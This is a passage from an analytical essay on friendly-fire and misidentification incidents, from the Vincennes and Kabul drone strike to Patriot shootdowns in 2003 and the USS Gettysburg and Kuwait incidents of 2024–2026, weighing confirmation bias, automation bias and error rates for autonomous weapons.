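An American strike cell in Qatar was trying to prevent another attack on the evacuation. It had intelligence that attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. The cell followed Ahmadi, an aid worker, for eight hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* describes a series of assumptions the cell made during that time. Ahmadi made several stops and loaded containers into the car, which can look much like a bomber's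 preparations from a drone. The people watching thought the containers probably held explosives, but they apparently held water.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

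The cell also missed a child. Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said's team found signs of a child in the footage from two minutes before the strike. He cautioned that his team had weeks to study the footage, while the cell had hours. That caution is fair for the child, because viewers who already know that children died will search the same images differently. It matters less for Ahmadi, whom the cell misidentified for eight hours. In Kabul, more time gave the watchers more ambiguous behaviour to fit to their theory, whereas the *Vincennes* crew's mistake is often blamed on having only seven minutes.

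Said also warned against drawing general conclusions about drone strikes from this "very unique" one, carried out under unusual threat and time pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that his own account raises questions about the methods behind the whole programme. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because the full report is classified. There is therefore less evidence from Kabul than from 1988 and 1994, and most of it is one investigator's summary.

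### How a label survives

In all three cases somebody labelled the target early. The airliner was labelled "assumed enemy", the Black Hawks Iraqi, and the target in Kabul a bomber. None of these labels was foolish. In the month before the airliner was shot down, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. A crew that guessed "military" for every aircraft it challenged would usually have been right.

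People can't correct a wrong label if they treat every observation as consistent with it. An attacking F-14 might be expected to use its radar, and the ship detected no radar signals. Rogers still listed this among his indications of a threat, noting that an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Crowe similarly reasoned that an attacker might use the civilian IFF code as camouflage. Both points are true, but if a radar signal would have indicated a fighter and silence also fits a fighter, the radar receiver can't provide evidence that the aircraft is an airliner. Over Iraq, the one-second friendly reply was interpreted as an equipment fault.

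How much a clue should change anyone's mind depends on a ratio:

**Strength of a clue = chance of seeing it if the label is right / chance of seeing it if the label is wrong**

The unanswered radio warnings were weak evidence of an attack. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. If an attacker never answers and a busy airline pilot fails to answer 80 percent of the time, silence multiplies the odds of an attacker by only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. Repeating the warning adds hardly any evidence, because a pilot who is not listening will miss every one. The ship's warnings were also vague, and some addressed an "Iranian F-14", which an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer.

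Independent checks could have caught the wrong labels. Suppose each of three people would accept a wrong label one time in ten. If they work separately, all three will accept it only once in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the second and third simply trust the first, the rate is still one in ten. The *Vincennes* crew and the F-15 pilots were close to the second case. Several people nominally reviewed the decision on the *Vincennes*, but Rogers trusted his adviser, who trusted the man shouting about altitude, who trusted the F-14 report. The commander who approved the attack by radio had no data link to check the ship's report.

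### Would a machine have done better?

People who think machines would make fewer such mistakes often cite the *Vincennes*, and part of their case is strong. The ship's computer had the correct altitude and IFF code, and it was not subject to fear. Software that compared each spoken report with the radar track could have flagged the false reports that the airliner was descending. Over Iraq, a rule that any friendly reply blocks an attack would probably have saved 26 lives, provided the fighter's equipment counted a one-second reply as valid.

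But Aegis had not identified the aircraft correctly either. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised the system as able to recognise aircraft types. It had a track, a speed, an altitude and a code that any aircraft could send. To decide from these whether to fire, an autonomous system would have needed a programmed rule for unknown aircraft that keep approaching and don't answer. If Crowe was right that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile, a machine following the same rule could have fired by mistake too, even with accurate data and no confirmation bias.

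The false F-14 code came partly from the equipment, so an automatic system that matched IFF replies to tracks in the same way would have made the supervisor's mistake faster. Fogarty recommended making the readout follow the selected aircraft. The F-15s' IFF sets failed to show replies that the AWACS was receiving, and a machine connected only to those sets would have missed them too. Patriot crews in 2003 made the opposite mistake from the *Vincennes* crew by trusting software that was wrong.

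Of the three cases, Kabul gives the least support to autonomous targeting. Software might have spotted the child, which would have mattered a great deal. But the basic error was misjudging Ahmadi's intentions, which no sensor measures. A program designed to detect a white Corolla visiting suspicious places would have flagged him too.

### Human judgment as a safeguard

These cases could just as easily be read as evidence that a person in the decision adds nothing. Every case involved people, often many, who had training and the authority to stop the attack. GAO quotes an Air Force estimate of more than 130 separate mistakes in the Black Hawk case alone.

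The same investigations also describe sound judgments. An officer on the *Vincennes* said that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers let it pass the 20-mile mark at which he had said he would fire, because the electronic evidence did not support the F-14 report. The captain of the *Sides* correctly left it alone. A week before the Black Hawks were shot down, an officer aboard an AWACS stopped an intercept after working out that the Iraqi aircraft was outside the no-fly zone. He succeeded because he had information the pilots lacked, noticed the problem in time and kept insisting when they ignored him. The officer on duty a week later had the same authority and was listening to the same kind of conversation, but he thought he had more time. Rules for human review would have to address that difference between the two officers, which they cannot do just by giving someone a veto.

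These cases don't give an error rate. They are famous because they ended in disaster, and the Pentagon defended the Kabul strike until journalists had investigated it, so mistakes that drew less attention may never have come to light. Investigators did not look for occasions when a crew labelled an aircraft early, explained away conflicting evidence and turned out to be right. Without those occasions for comparison, nobody can say how much more often confirmation bias leads to a wrong attack than to a correct one.

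The reports give some of the figures needed to estimate an error rate. Fogarty put commercial traffic over the Gulf at more than 1,000 flights a week. American warships had been escorting tankers there for about a year, so roughly 50,000 airliners had crossed the area and the Navy had shot down one, or 0.002 percent. This understates the error rate per encounter, because the ships never tracked many of those flights and most others were high up and easy to recognise. Fogarty describes only one earlier case in which an American ship there fired missiles at an aircraft, an Iranian fighter in April 1988, so one of the two engagements he describes was a mistake.

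The record in northern Iraq looks similar. The operation had logged more than 50,000 flying hours without a major accident, and its fighters had shot down one Iraqi aircraft before they destroyed the Black Hawks. Two engagements are far too few to estimate an error rate, and ending the count with the Black Hawks makes the rate look higher.

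## Patriot missiles in Iraq in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and short-range missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. In both shootdowns, the software first misidentified the jet, and the crew then trusted that identification. The shootdowns are therefore among the closest wartime precedents for an autonomous weapon misidentifying its target.

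### How Patriot classifies and engages

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van where the operators sit. The radar follows each object as a "track", a running record of its position and movement. Software classifies the track as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software relies largely on how the object flies and whether it answers an IFF query. A friendly aircraft that flies somewhat like a missile and doesn't answer can therefore appear on the screen as a missile.

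Patriot's operators choose how much to leave to the software, and CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes the options. Either a person (manual identification) or the software (automatic identification) labels each track as friendly, hostile or unknown. In semi-automatic engagement, the software ranks the threats and a person orders each shot. In automatic engagement, the system fires unless a person stops it, so Patriot counts as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions.

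John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers where the automatic mode came from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where it could hit friendly aircraft.

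When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Patriot's apparent success against them made the Army trust the mode, and by 2002 its written guidance made automatic engagement the default.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

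The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributing failures. One was that the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

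The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They knew little about what else was flying nearby.

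A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack, so the software was counting the lack of a reply as part of the evidence for a missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, so an IFF failure on one flight in a thousand would have left about 41 friendly flights unable to reply. All nine real missiles that Patriot engaged in the war were ballistic missiles, and none was an anti-radiation missile.

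Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry gives about a minute. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains its figure. The inquiry also thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the target is a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that waits may be killed.

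US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command found no negligence and disciplined no one.

### The F-16

Two days later a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16. The pilot took the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. According to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, his missile destroyed the battery's radar.

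In this case a person misidentified the target, although the Patriot's behaviour had given him a reason to. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, says that pilots were afraid to fly near Patriots because the radars so often locked onto them. One of these pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003).

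### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted each target checked again before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the software could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. The command centre overseeing the battery also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected what appeared to be a missile heading toward it and the troops it was protecting. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. The command centre then ordered two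 launches, and White was killed.

Hawley gives a different account of how the incident ended, in which electromagnetic interference had created a false track and there was no ballistic missile. The officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were still in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that searches for its target with its own seeker as it gets close, and the seeker found White's aircraft.

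The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's account explains more, since Central Command did not say in its public summary how the operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false ballistic trajectories, known as "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second battery did not independently confirm the first one's report, because both reports could have come from the same interference.

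The standby arrangement was meant to require a human decision before each shot. If Hawley is right, it also turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley thought relied on hindsight. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It often had too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified several general failures. One was that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix.

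The Board also found that air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft covered the same airspace but lacked the links and software to combine their tracks reliably. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and in some cases even its connection to its own battalion was weak. The Board's other criticism was that Patriot operated in a largely automatic way, which suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

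Hawley's investigation began when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found that several operational tests long before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers had not fully fixed this in later software, and training and operating procedures did not include the warnings. Crews went to war believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

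Their training encouraged that belief. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment and thought Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. In slides for an MIT course, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, Bertuccelli (2004) notes that the console simulators did not train crews for false targets. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

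Hawley had heard of near misses with the automatic mode in 1991, and in 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's lead technical investigators told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley has a personal interest in this account, but the Defense Science Board blamed many of the same things. He also criticises his own colleagues, who had spent 20 years assessing Patriot's human factors without raising the alarm.

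It is less clear whether better operators would have prevented the shootdowns. *Machine Failing* doubts that they would have, because the poor IFF left crews with little time or information to overrule the software. It puts more of the blame on how the Army buys software, because soldiers first try it when the basic design is already too expensive to change. The Board and Hawley have more confidence in expert crews with real control.

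Either remedy might have saved the Tornado. Tighter criteria could have kept the software from classifying the aircraft as a missile, and a more patient crew could have waited for the software to correct the error. But tighter criteria have the advantage of not relying on the crew to be alert and sceptical at a quarter to three in the morning.

Nominal human approval was not enough to prevent friendly fire. CSET says that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing at the wrong radar track. According to Hawley, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

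### Two in 11 or one in 20,000

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft. The error rate was therefore 18 percent per engagement. This estimate is very rough because there were so few engagements, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. *Machine Failing* gives a rate of 25 percent, or three in 12, but it counts the F-16 incident, in which Patriot didn't fire.

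Two shootdowns in the 41,000 coalition sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, or 0.005 percent. This figure is close to a per-encounter error rate. A defender of Patriot could accurately quote it, as a critic could the 18 percent.

They differ so much because of the base rate. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft sorties to enemy missiles engaged at roughly 4,000 to one. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that the coalition had quickly won control of the air, so Patriot crews mostly saw allied planes instead of the masses of missiles they might have faced.

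If Patriot had wrongly attacked one sortie in 10,000, it would have made about four wrong engagements over 41,000 sorties. With nine correct engagements, 31 percent of the total would have been wrong. To reduce that share to 1 percent, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties.

Sorties are only a stand-in for encounters, and other reasonable denominators give very different rates.

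| Two wrong attacks divided by | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% |
| About 19,000 sorties flown by 2 April, if they were evenly spread | 1 in 9,600 |
| 41,000 sorties in 30 days | 1 in 20,500 |
| 2.5 million possible observations, if all 60 or so batteries saw every sortie | 1 in 1.2 million |

The 19,000 figure matters because after White's death the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no launches after that, so counting the later sorties makes the automatic mode look safer than it was. The 2.5 million figure is an upper limit because many flights never came near most of the batteries, though the Board put the number of possible observations in the millions.

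The flights also differed in risk. An aircraft descending toward a battery without an IFF response tested the software far more than one cruising past with a working IFF. And if the F/A-18 was hit because of a ghost track, the software registered a missile where there was none, and a count of aircraft is little help in estimating how often that happens.

Even a perfect count of encounters would give only the combined error rate of the software and the crews. The software may have mislabelled many more aircraft that the crews chose not to attack. Without a count of those cases, the 2003 record can't show how often Patriot would have fired wrongly if it had operated autonomously.

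### The case for automation

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson who said Patriots did not fire at six other missiles because of where those missiles were going to land.

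Crews had little time to do this by hand. Bertuccelli puts the flight time of an Al Samoud, one of the Iraqi missiles, at three to four minutes. He estimates that detecting a launch takes 20 seconds, checking the target 10 to 60, and preparing an interceptor 20. The total of up to 100 seconds may be manageable for one missile, but a crew facing a dozen at once could not go through the same steps for each. Hawley, who is skeptical of the automatic mode, agrees that a mass attack requires something like it.

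Missing a missile can also be much worse than shooting down a friend. In 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers, after a Patriot failed to intercept it. (The cause was a timing error that built up when the computer ran for too long without a restart, so this was a software failure too.)

If a missed missile would kill 28 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, and the interceptor always works, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance p that the target is real satisfies:

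**28p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/30, about 7 percent**

On those numbers, a crew with serious doubts about its screen should still fire. But the calculation assumes that the crew can only fire now or do nothing. Sometimes a crew can wait a few seconds or ask another unit, and then even a small chance of hitting a friendly aircraft may be worth avoiding. The 7 percent also has to be the chance of a real missile after accounting for how rare missiles are compared with friendly aircraft. A crew that has never been told about false targets will probably overestimate that chance.

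The success against missiles is also limited evidence. With the same kind of 95 percent interval, nine successes out of nine are consistent with a true success rate as low as 66 percent. The Board noted that the missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight, though their short range and the need to intercept them high up made them somewhat harder to hit. Nine missiles are also far fewer than in the kind of mass attack for which the automatic mode is most useful.

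Tighter human control also had a drawback. Crews often don't have time to get permission from outside the battery when dealing with ballistic missiles, so in Hawley's view the Air Force's restriction took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### The next software and after

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to have more oversight and control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. It also asked for a fix to Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The full report is classified, but in an extract that Hawley quotes, the board recommends training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

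The Army designed its next major software version, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. It also tried a larger command post for engagement decisions, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough. Operational testing began in 2006, and Hawley's team evaluated human performance.

Fratricides happened again in the test, as did dropped tracks, lost network connections and other conditions that could lead to fratricide. Hawley calls all of these "still all-too-frequent" but gives no count, so there is no error rate to compare with 2003. The test unit was also badly prepared, and the testers rewrote some events to work around its weaknesses. The results therefore can't be used to separate software faults from training faults. Even so, the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems.

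The Pentagon's test office reached a similar conclusion about training. Its 2007 assessment, *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, found that some PDB-6 tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. It also found that Patriot worked much better with other air-defence systems than it had in 2002. The Army had only one simulator of the kind the test needed, so it could test only one battery at a time and could not recreate two batteries misleading each other, as they had before White's death. It bought a second simulator for the next round.

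By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, had added oversight to the engagement process and was teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. The Air Force still had to authorise every shot. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved on before they became really proficient. When tests of new software departed from the planned script, the same kinds of errors recurred.

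The equipment changed more slowly than the Board had expected. The Board thought a new system called MEADS would replace Patriot by about 2015, but the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, later reported a decision not to field MEADS. Patriot got further upgrades instead. One, PDB-8, was meant to reduce false tracks and improve identification with a newer IFF mode, Mode 5.

After testing PDB-8 in 2017, DOT&E judged that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. It had reached the same judgment after testing three earlier versions, starting with PDB-6. In its 2018 report, DOT&E rated PDB-8 at least as effective as the previous version, but noted the same training problems and some new problems in how operators and equipment worked together.

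Two recommendations directly relevant to the Tornado shootdown were still open in the 2017 report. The test office had recommended since 2005 that the Army test Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. It had also recommended since 2007 a flight test against a realistic anti-radiation missile, because Patriot's software had misclassified the Tornado as one.

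## USS Gettysburg in 2024 and the Kuwaiti shootdowns of 2026

Two decades after the Patriot shootdowns, American ships and fighters had Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF, and data networks meant to show them each other's positions. The US cruiser *Gettysburg* still shot down an American fighter in December 2024, and Kuwaiti forces shot down three more on one morning in March 2026. All eight people aboard the four jets survived.

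In December 2025, the Navy released a heavily redacted, 152-page investigation of the *Gettysburg* shootdown. Investigators have published no findings on the Kuwaiti shootdowns, so that case supports far fewer conclusions.

### What the cruiser had to work with

The *Gettysburg* ran air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group in the Red Sea. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement fighting from Yemen, had tried to hit Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. American Homefront Project (2025) reported that the cruiser had the latest version of Aegis, the combat system the *Vincennes* used in 1988.

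Besides radar and IFF, the crew had Link 16, a radio data network on which each aircraft broadcasts its identity and position. A second network, CEC, provided another independent way to identify aircraft. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft was also watching from above.

Much of this equipment worked badly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of intermittent IFF faults. Old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies failed to appear, and the system did not match replies to the tracks from CEC. Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks.

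The crew also had little practice with the rest of the strike group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut the group's planned ten-day exercise to two days.

### The night of the shootdown

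The times below are in GMT, three hours behind Yemen, and come mainly from the Air Force Times account. The public record gives exact minutes only for the shooting itself.

| Time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strike group launches its first attack on Houthi targets. The *Gettysburg* had no part in planning it. |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down. |
| Evening | The Houthis hit back sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Commanders reassign some strike aircraft to defend the ships. |
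| Shortly before 23:25 | The defending fighters head back to the carrier. The *Gettysburg* changes its watch team and lands a helicopter. |
| 23:25 | The *Gettysburg* fires a missile at an F/A-18 that has been refuelling other jets. Its crew ejects before the missile hits. Someone calls over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." |
| By 23:26 | The *Gettysburg* fires at a second F/A-18 and narrowly misses. |
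| About 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has gone almost five minutes without ordering anyone to hold fire. |

Several things went wrong as the fighters were returning. A cruiser shuts down part of its radar when a helicopter lands, to avoid harming the aircraft, and the *Gettysburg* restored full coverage only shortly before it fired. The Hawkeye's radar and the cruiser's IFF were also malfunctioning. According to TWZ, the watch team did not know about the IFF fault.

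Many of the team also did not understand the plan for the friendly aircraft's return, and people aboard thought that all of them had already landed. The captain, Justin Hodges, had been surprised to learn that strike jets were now flying air defence, and had called his superiors to voice concern.

The jets therefore appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown contacts, and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The guess had some basis, since the strike group had shot down two such missiles and two attack drones that night, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, and a jet returning to a carrier flies toward it much as a missile would. The Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot batteries destroyed in 2003 were also returning to base.

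The refuelling jet's crew saw the missile leave the ship and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned toward them. The second crew, who had just taken fuel from that jet, considered ejecting. Their pilot lit the afterburners and held off ejecting a moment longer, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

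A list of aircraft losses would therefore show only one error, although the ship had treated three friendly aircraft as targets. An error that by luck destroyed no aircraft would not appear on the list at all. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship in the same campaign fired at an American Reaper drone, but its missiles failed to reach the drone because of a fault in the ship's radar system.

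Nobody has published the number of engagements needed to calculate how often ships in this position shoot at the wrong target. If the group's four confirmed kills and the two shots at friendly jets were all the engagements that night, a third were wrong. But this night is only known because it went badly. The same two shots equal about 1 percent of the 200 or more Houthi attempts since October 2023, though the Navy didn't necessarily fire back at every one. The error rate for the whole campaign is probably closer to 1 percent than to a third.

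### Who could have stopped it

Investigators concluded that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The strike group lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and insisting when a superior is making a mistake.

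The strike group's lawyer was the first person on its staff to notice something seriously wrong. At 23:25 the lawyer saw the blue marks of friendly aircraft on what the group had identified as a cruise missile. Word of possible friendly fire then spread, but calls to cease fire were either not heard or ignored. Investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot.

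Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. By his account, at least one operator on the *Gettysburg* had earlier received a friendly Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar picked up the jet again, the crew labelled it an incoming missile. A second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier also said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act.

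Eyer wrote this before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources, so the details are less certain than the official findings. They fit the investigators' conclusion and resemble the loss of the Black Hawks in 1994, when people aboard a radar aircraft had information showing friendly helicopters but the fighter pilots never heard it.

About a minute separated the two shots, and the battle watch captain went almost five minutes without giving an order. With a weapon that fires unless a supervisor intervenes, even a supervisor who needed two minutes to work out what was happening would have been too late to save either jet.

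### Was it the captain's fault?

The investigation criticized Hodges most. It found that his decision to shoot was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him and "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a good one.

These findings are compatible only if "available" includes information that the crew had, or could have obtained, but that never reached the captain. That standard is a fair way to judge a ship, but it is less useful for judging what a sensible person in his position would have done with what he had been told. Eyer suspected that the Navy would blame a "sacrificial captain" to avoid awkward questions about training and software.

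The Navy's short account gives some support to that suspicion. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error to too little joint training, weak backup and poor cohesion, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. But the full investigation does discuss the equipment, and says action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and an unpractised group.

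A different captain of the Gettysburg would still have had the same faulty display. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

### Degraded equipment as a combat condition

Designers should expect weapons to be used while some of their identification equipment is broken. IFF had also failed in 2003, and on the *Gettysburg* the faults had recurred for weeks before anyone fired.

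A fault is especially dangerous if the crew doesn't know about it. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A missing IFF reply is fairly strong evidence that a contact is not a friend if the system works, but means very little if it doesn't.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that a missile never replies, and that working IFF fails to show a reply from 2 percent of friendly aircraft. Silence then multiplies the odds of a missile by 1 / 0.02, or 50. If a fault hides half of all friendly replies, silence multiplies the odds by only 1 / 0.5, or 2. Now suppose there is one missile for every ten friendly jets approaching the ship:

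- **IFF working:** (1/10) × 50 = 5, or five to one in favour of a missile (83 percent).
- **IFF faulty:** (1/10) × 2 = 0.2, or five to one against (17 percent).

A crew that doesn't know about the fault will be about 83 percent sure when it should be 17 percent sure. It may reason correctly from what it believes and still shoot at a friend most of the time. Software would make the same mistake if its designers had assumed the equipment always worked.

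Backup systems, like human reviewers, add little protection if they depend on one another. Eyer writes that Link 16 position messages, electronic-warfare reports and Mode 5 replies were all getting stuck in the same part of Aegis, so one faulty component could hide all three kinds of evidence from the crew. CEC should have been a separate safeguard, but by his account it was down that night and the ship had not reported the outage.

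Eyer also describes an automatic safeguard in which the ship's missile system sends a Mode 5 query before any shot and will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. A rule like that would probably have saved the Black Hawks. It did not prevent the attack by the *Gettysburg* because, according to Eyer, Mode 5 messages sometimes failed to get through the software. The rule let the ship fire unless it received a valid reply, so a friendly aircraft whose reply was lost could be fired on like an enemy.

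The designer could reverse the rule and block every shot unless the IFF equipment had recently been shown to work, for example by getting a reply from an aircraft already known to be friendly. But a ship whose IFF had failed could then not defend itself against a real missile unless someone overrode the block, and the Houthis had fired real missiles at the group that same night. A less drastic version would warn the crew about the fault and let them decide. Either version would be more useful if testers tried it with broken equipment before it was used in combat.

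### The three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at countries around the Gulf, including Kuwait, where a drone killed six American soldiers on 1 March.

US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15Es during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. The incident occurred at 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait (11:03 p.m. on 1 March in Washington). All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command did not say what kind of air defences fired, or why.

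A missile battery on the ground at first seemed a likely cause of the shootdowns, but by 3 March people familiar with the matter had told reporters they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Central Command declined to comment. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by EurAsian Times, reported that one F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. Binnie, in *Iran conflict 2026*, says the claim that a single fighter was responsible is uncorroborated.

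All six F-15E crew members survived, which gives the fighter theory some indirect support. A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that their survival suggested shots from behind with small heat-seeking missiles. Such missiles give off no radar signal, so the crews may have had no warning.

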